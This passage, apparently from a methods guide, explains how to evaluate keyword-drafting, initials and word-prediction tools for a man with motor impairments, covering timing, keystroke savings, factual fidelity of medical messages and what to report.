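2. They agree on a standard for each kind before he sees any drafts. A request passes if the recipient could do what he wanted. Personal news passes if he would have sent it unchanged had editing cost him nothing. A medical report passes only if it carries every fact unaltered and adds none.
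3. The evaluator prepares 15 cards of each kind for a private-facts test, with four facts on each.
4. He practises with both new tools until his speed levels off.
5. On each of five days he writes nine messages, one of each kind with each method. A random draw decides which card goes with which method, and in what order. The nine messages take about 25 minutes.
6. Each day he also types one short phrase with all suggestions switched off, which gives his time per key.
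7. The software logs every selection with its time, and saves every list and draft it offers, including those he rejects.
8. Two people who do not know which method he used score the facts in each message, and he reviews any extra claims.
9. The next day he rereads his messages and answers whether he would change anything. At ten seconds to read and four to answer, nine messages take about two minutes.

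The evaluator has to fix both baselines, letter-by-letter typing and the participant's usual keyboard, before looking at any results. For a card answered with a draft, the evaluator can't know how long the participant's own message would have been. But the cards are assigned at random, so the average length of the messages he writes on his usual keyboard, here 90 characters, is a fair estimate.

### Timing and counting one message

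One medical card lists four facts: his leg spasms are worse at night, this began on Tuesday, he took two more pills than usual, and they made no difference. On his own, he would write "My leg spasms have been worse at night since Tuesday. I took two more pills but no change."

He enters *spasm tue 2 pills* into the drafting tool, which returns "My leg spasms have been worse since Tuesday, so I've been taking two pills. Could we talk about the dose?"

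| Step | Selections | Seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Types the keywords | 17 | 68 |
| Reads the draft | 0 | 25 |
| Accepts it | 1 | 4 |
| Highlights the question and types *they did not help* over it | 20 | 80 |
| Total | 38 | 177 |

An evaluator can estimate reading time before the trial. Yang and Kristensson multiply the number of words in a suggested sentence by the time the user takes to check a word list. At 1.2 seconds per check, this 20-word draft would take 24 seconds to read. The estimate is useful for planning, but the reading time logged in the trial should replace it.

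When to start the clock matters more for drafts than for typing. MacKenzie (2002), in *A Note on Calculating Text Entry Speed*, points out that a clock started at the first character misses the preparation for it, so the evaluator should subtract one character from the count, making a 43-character phrase count as 42. This correction does not work for a draft, because the first key of the cue is not the first character of the message. *AdaptType* (2026), a study of virtual-reality typing for people with upper-body motor impairments, times its editing tasks from the first input until the participant confirms the result. This includes a final reread, but not the time spent deciding what to enter, which the evaluator should log separately. The times below run from the start of the first selection to when he is ready to send.

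Wobbrock (2007), in *Measures of Text Entry Performance*, asks researchers to state exactly which actions they count, including those that produce no text, such as a Shift press. *Using Large Language Models to Accelerate Communication* does not count the press that speaks the finished phrase, but Trnka and McCoy do. If a user enters *nt* and speaks the suggested "No thanks", the saving is 78% without the press (2 selections instead of 9) and 70% with it (3 instead of 10). For a 90-character message, the difference is less than a percentage point. The counts below omit this press for every method.

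### Speed and effort

With the word list he makes 45 selections a message. Each takes five seconds because he checks the list as he goes.

With initials, he types 18 letters and picks two sentences. Each pick takes him 20 seconds, including reading. For 12 of his 30 sentences, the first list is wrong, so he needs five more selections and a second list, which adds 40 seconds.

Drafting takes 18 selections (72 seconds) and 25 seconds of reading. Six of his 15 drafts need an 80-second repair, so the average time per draft is 72 + 25 + 0.4 × 80 = 129 seconds.

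| Method | Selections | Savings against letters | Seconds | Words a minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letters only (calculated) | 90 | – | 360 | 3.0 |
| Word prediction | 45 | 50% | 225 | 4.8 |
| Initials | 24 | 73% | 144 | 7.5 |
| Draft from keywords | 26 | 71% | 129 | 8.4 |

The words per minute for drafting are calculated from the 18 words of his own message, however long the draft is. Typing initials saves the most keystrokes, but drafting is fastest.

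Thompson, Blain-Moraes and Huggins (2013), in *Performance assessment in brain-computer interface-based augmentative and alternative communication*, recommend dividing the average benefit of a selection by the average time it takes, which helps explain the difference. If the benefit is counted in characters of his own message, each selection yields 2.0 characters with the word list, 3.5 with drafting and 3.8 with initials. Including reading, a selection takes about five seconds with the word list or drafting and six with initials. Drafting does better than the word list only because each selection produces more text. Initials produce slightly more text than drafting, but the extra time he spends reading lists of similar sentences cancels the advantage.

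Drafting is only 15 seconds faster than typing initials before counting planning time. The two tools would tie if he spent 15 seconds longer choosing keywords than preparing to type initials.

### What the messages said

The next table splits the results by kind of message. Each row covers five messages and 20 facts. Invented claims are those he had not left to the system.

| Message and method | Seconds | Carried | Altered | Missing | Invented | Messages that passed |
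|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request, word prediction | 225 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Request, initials | 128 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Request, draft | 113 | 19 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| News, word prediction | 225 | 19 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| News, initials | 144 | 19 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| News, draft | 129 | 18 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Medical, word prediction | 225 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Medical, initials | 160 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
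| Medical, draft | 145 | 15 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Drafting is the fastest method for all three kinds of message. It is also good enough for routine requests, since the recipient could act on every one. Whether to use it for personal news is his decision. He might accept that he would have worded two messages in five differently if drafting saves him a minute and a half on each message, and he might feel differently about a message to his sister than about one to a neighbour.

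The tool is unsuitable for medical reports. The message about spasms still had errors after he edited it. He removed the invented question and added that the pills did not help, but he did not notice that the draft had changed "two more pills" to "two pills". If he normally takes three a day, his doctor will think he cut down to two, when he took five. The message also leaves out that the spasms come at night.

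Correcting the failed reports also removes the speed advantage. If every failure is noticed and leads to a follow-up message on his usual keyboard, the average report takes 145 + 0.6 × 225 = 280 seconds, longer than writing it with word prediction.

Avoiding drafts for medical reports adds very little to his average time per message. Suppose 60% of his messages are requests, 30% are news and 10% are medical reports. With drafts for every message, the average is 121.0 seconds. Using initials for the medical reports raises it to 122.5 seconds, and using word prediction for them raises it to 129.0.

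Pooling the different kinds of drafts would hide the problem with the medical ones. Overall, the drafts included 87% of the 60 facts, which might look acceptable. Counting only invented claims would make the medical drafts look best, because they had the fewest.

Combining speed and fidelity in one score would not settle which tool is better. Wobbrock describes an adjusted entry rate, which multiplies words a minute by (1 − *U*)*ᵃ*, where *U* is the share of errors left in the text and *a* is an exponent the researcher chooses, usually 1. The medical drafts run at 7.4 words a minute with a quarter of the facts wrong or missing. Treating those facts as the errors gives 5.6 words a minute when *a* is 1 and 4.2 when *a* is 2, compared with 4.8 for word prediction. Wobbrock calls the measure rather arbitrary, and here the choice of exponent would decide which tool a patient uses to write to his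 doctor.

Five messages in each cell is a small sample. The three failed reports were all drafts, on three different days. Each day's medical reports included one by each method, so if the method made no difference, each failure had a one in three chance of being the draft. The chance that all three were drafts is 1/27, or about 4%, which is fair evidence against drafting. The evidence in favour of initials is weaker. Someone whose reports fail 45% of the time would produce five good ones in a row about once in twenty attempts. Ruling out a failure rate of 20% with the same confidence takes 14 reports without a failure, so an evaluator should give the exacting kind of message more cards than the others.

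### What to report

Typing studies often leave out details that other researchers need. Koester and Arthanat (2018) checked 42 studies of people with physical disabilities against 40 indicators of good design and reporting. The average study fully met 59% of them, and only 48% of those about the participants. For a drafting system, a report needs at least the following:

- Raw selections. The report should give selections per message, time per selection and selection errors separately from the speed of the finished text. Thompson and colleagues recommend the same separation for brain-controlled keyboards. If a better eye tracker cut this man's time to three seconds a selection, his drafts would take 103 seconds instead of 129 with no change to the software.
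- The baseline. Readers need the length of the user's own messages, how the evaluator estimated it, and the selections needed on the user's current equipment.
- Time with reading and repair. Planning, entering the cue, reading and repairing should each have their own figure, along with the share of drafts that needed repair.
- The level of fidelity. The report should state the standard for each kind of message, who set it and when, and give facts carried, altered, missing and invented for each kind.
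- Refusals. These include drafts the user rejected, messages they would not write with the assigned method, and sessions they cut short. Wobbrock asks researchers who discard trials to report them as a percentage of all trials.
- The spread between people. Koester and Arthanat, in *Recommendations For The Design, Conduct, And Reporting Of Research On Text Entry*, prefer a result for every participant, with their equipment, experience and functional abilities. Combining studies requires at least the number of people, the mean and the standard deviation. If three users save 96 seconds, save 60 and lose 36, the mean saving is 40 seconds and the standard deviation 68, and the third person should keep their old keyboard.

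*The Single-Case Reporting Guideline In BEhavioural Interventions (SCRIBE) 2016 Statement* (Tate, Perdices and colleagues, 2016) gives a 26-item checklist for reporting trials like this one. Experts in single-case research agreed on it through two rounds of surveys and a two-day meeting. Several items are easy to overlook in a software trial. Researchers should report any change in procedure after the start, which should include an update to the language model. They should also report how they checked that each condition ran as planned, for example that he used initials when the draw assigned them, and any adverse events, such as eye strain, with the phase in which they happened. The checklist gives no advice on designing a trial or analysing its results.

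How an evaluator counts rejected drafts can change which method ranks first. The man in the example used every draft. If he had rejected two of the 15 after reading them and typed those messages with the word list, each would have taken 97 + 225 = 322 seconds. Counting them under drafting, the method the draw assigned them to, would raise its average from 129 to 155 seconds, slower than initials. Dropping them as incomplete trials would leave drafting in first place.

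Excluding participants has a similar effect. *A systematic review of research on augmentative and alternative communication brain-computer interface systems* found that 8 of 73 studies reported accuracy only for participants who reached a set level of performance. Some others reported only each person's best result. Thompson and colleagues note that a time limit can also exclude people unintentionally, since only those who perform well finish the sentence.

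### Faults and how they show in the data

Many mistakes leave a trace that an evaluator, or a reader with access to the raw data, can look for.

| Fault | Sign in the data |
|---|---|
| The draft's own length serves as the baseline | Savings rise with the length of the draft, while selections per message stay the same |
| The time leaves out reading | Total time equals selections multiplied by time per key (here 26 × 4 = 104 seconds instead of 129) |
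| The evaluator dropped refused drafts | One method has fewer messages than the draw assigned to it |
| The user was still learning a new tool | Its times are still falling on the last day, while those for the usual keyboard are level |
| The supplier updated the model during the trial | Results for one method jump on a single date |
| The user was tired by the end of each session | Time per selection rises with a message's position in the session, whatever the method |
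| The tool had access to the card, or the facts were easy to guess | Drafts contain facts that are missing from both the cue and the stored text |
| The evaluator took acceptance as approval | The next day, the user wants to change drafts that they accepted as they stood |

Some of these signs can have harmless causes. Times with a new tool may fall on the last day because that day's cards were easier, so the evaluator should compare them with times on the usual keyboard that same day. A draft may contain one private fact by luck, but if drafts for several cards contain private facts, the evaluator should check what the tool could read.
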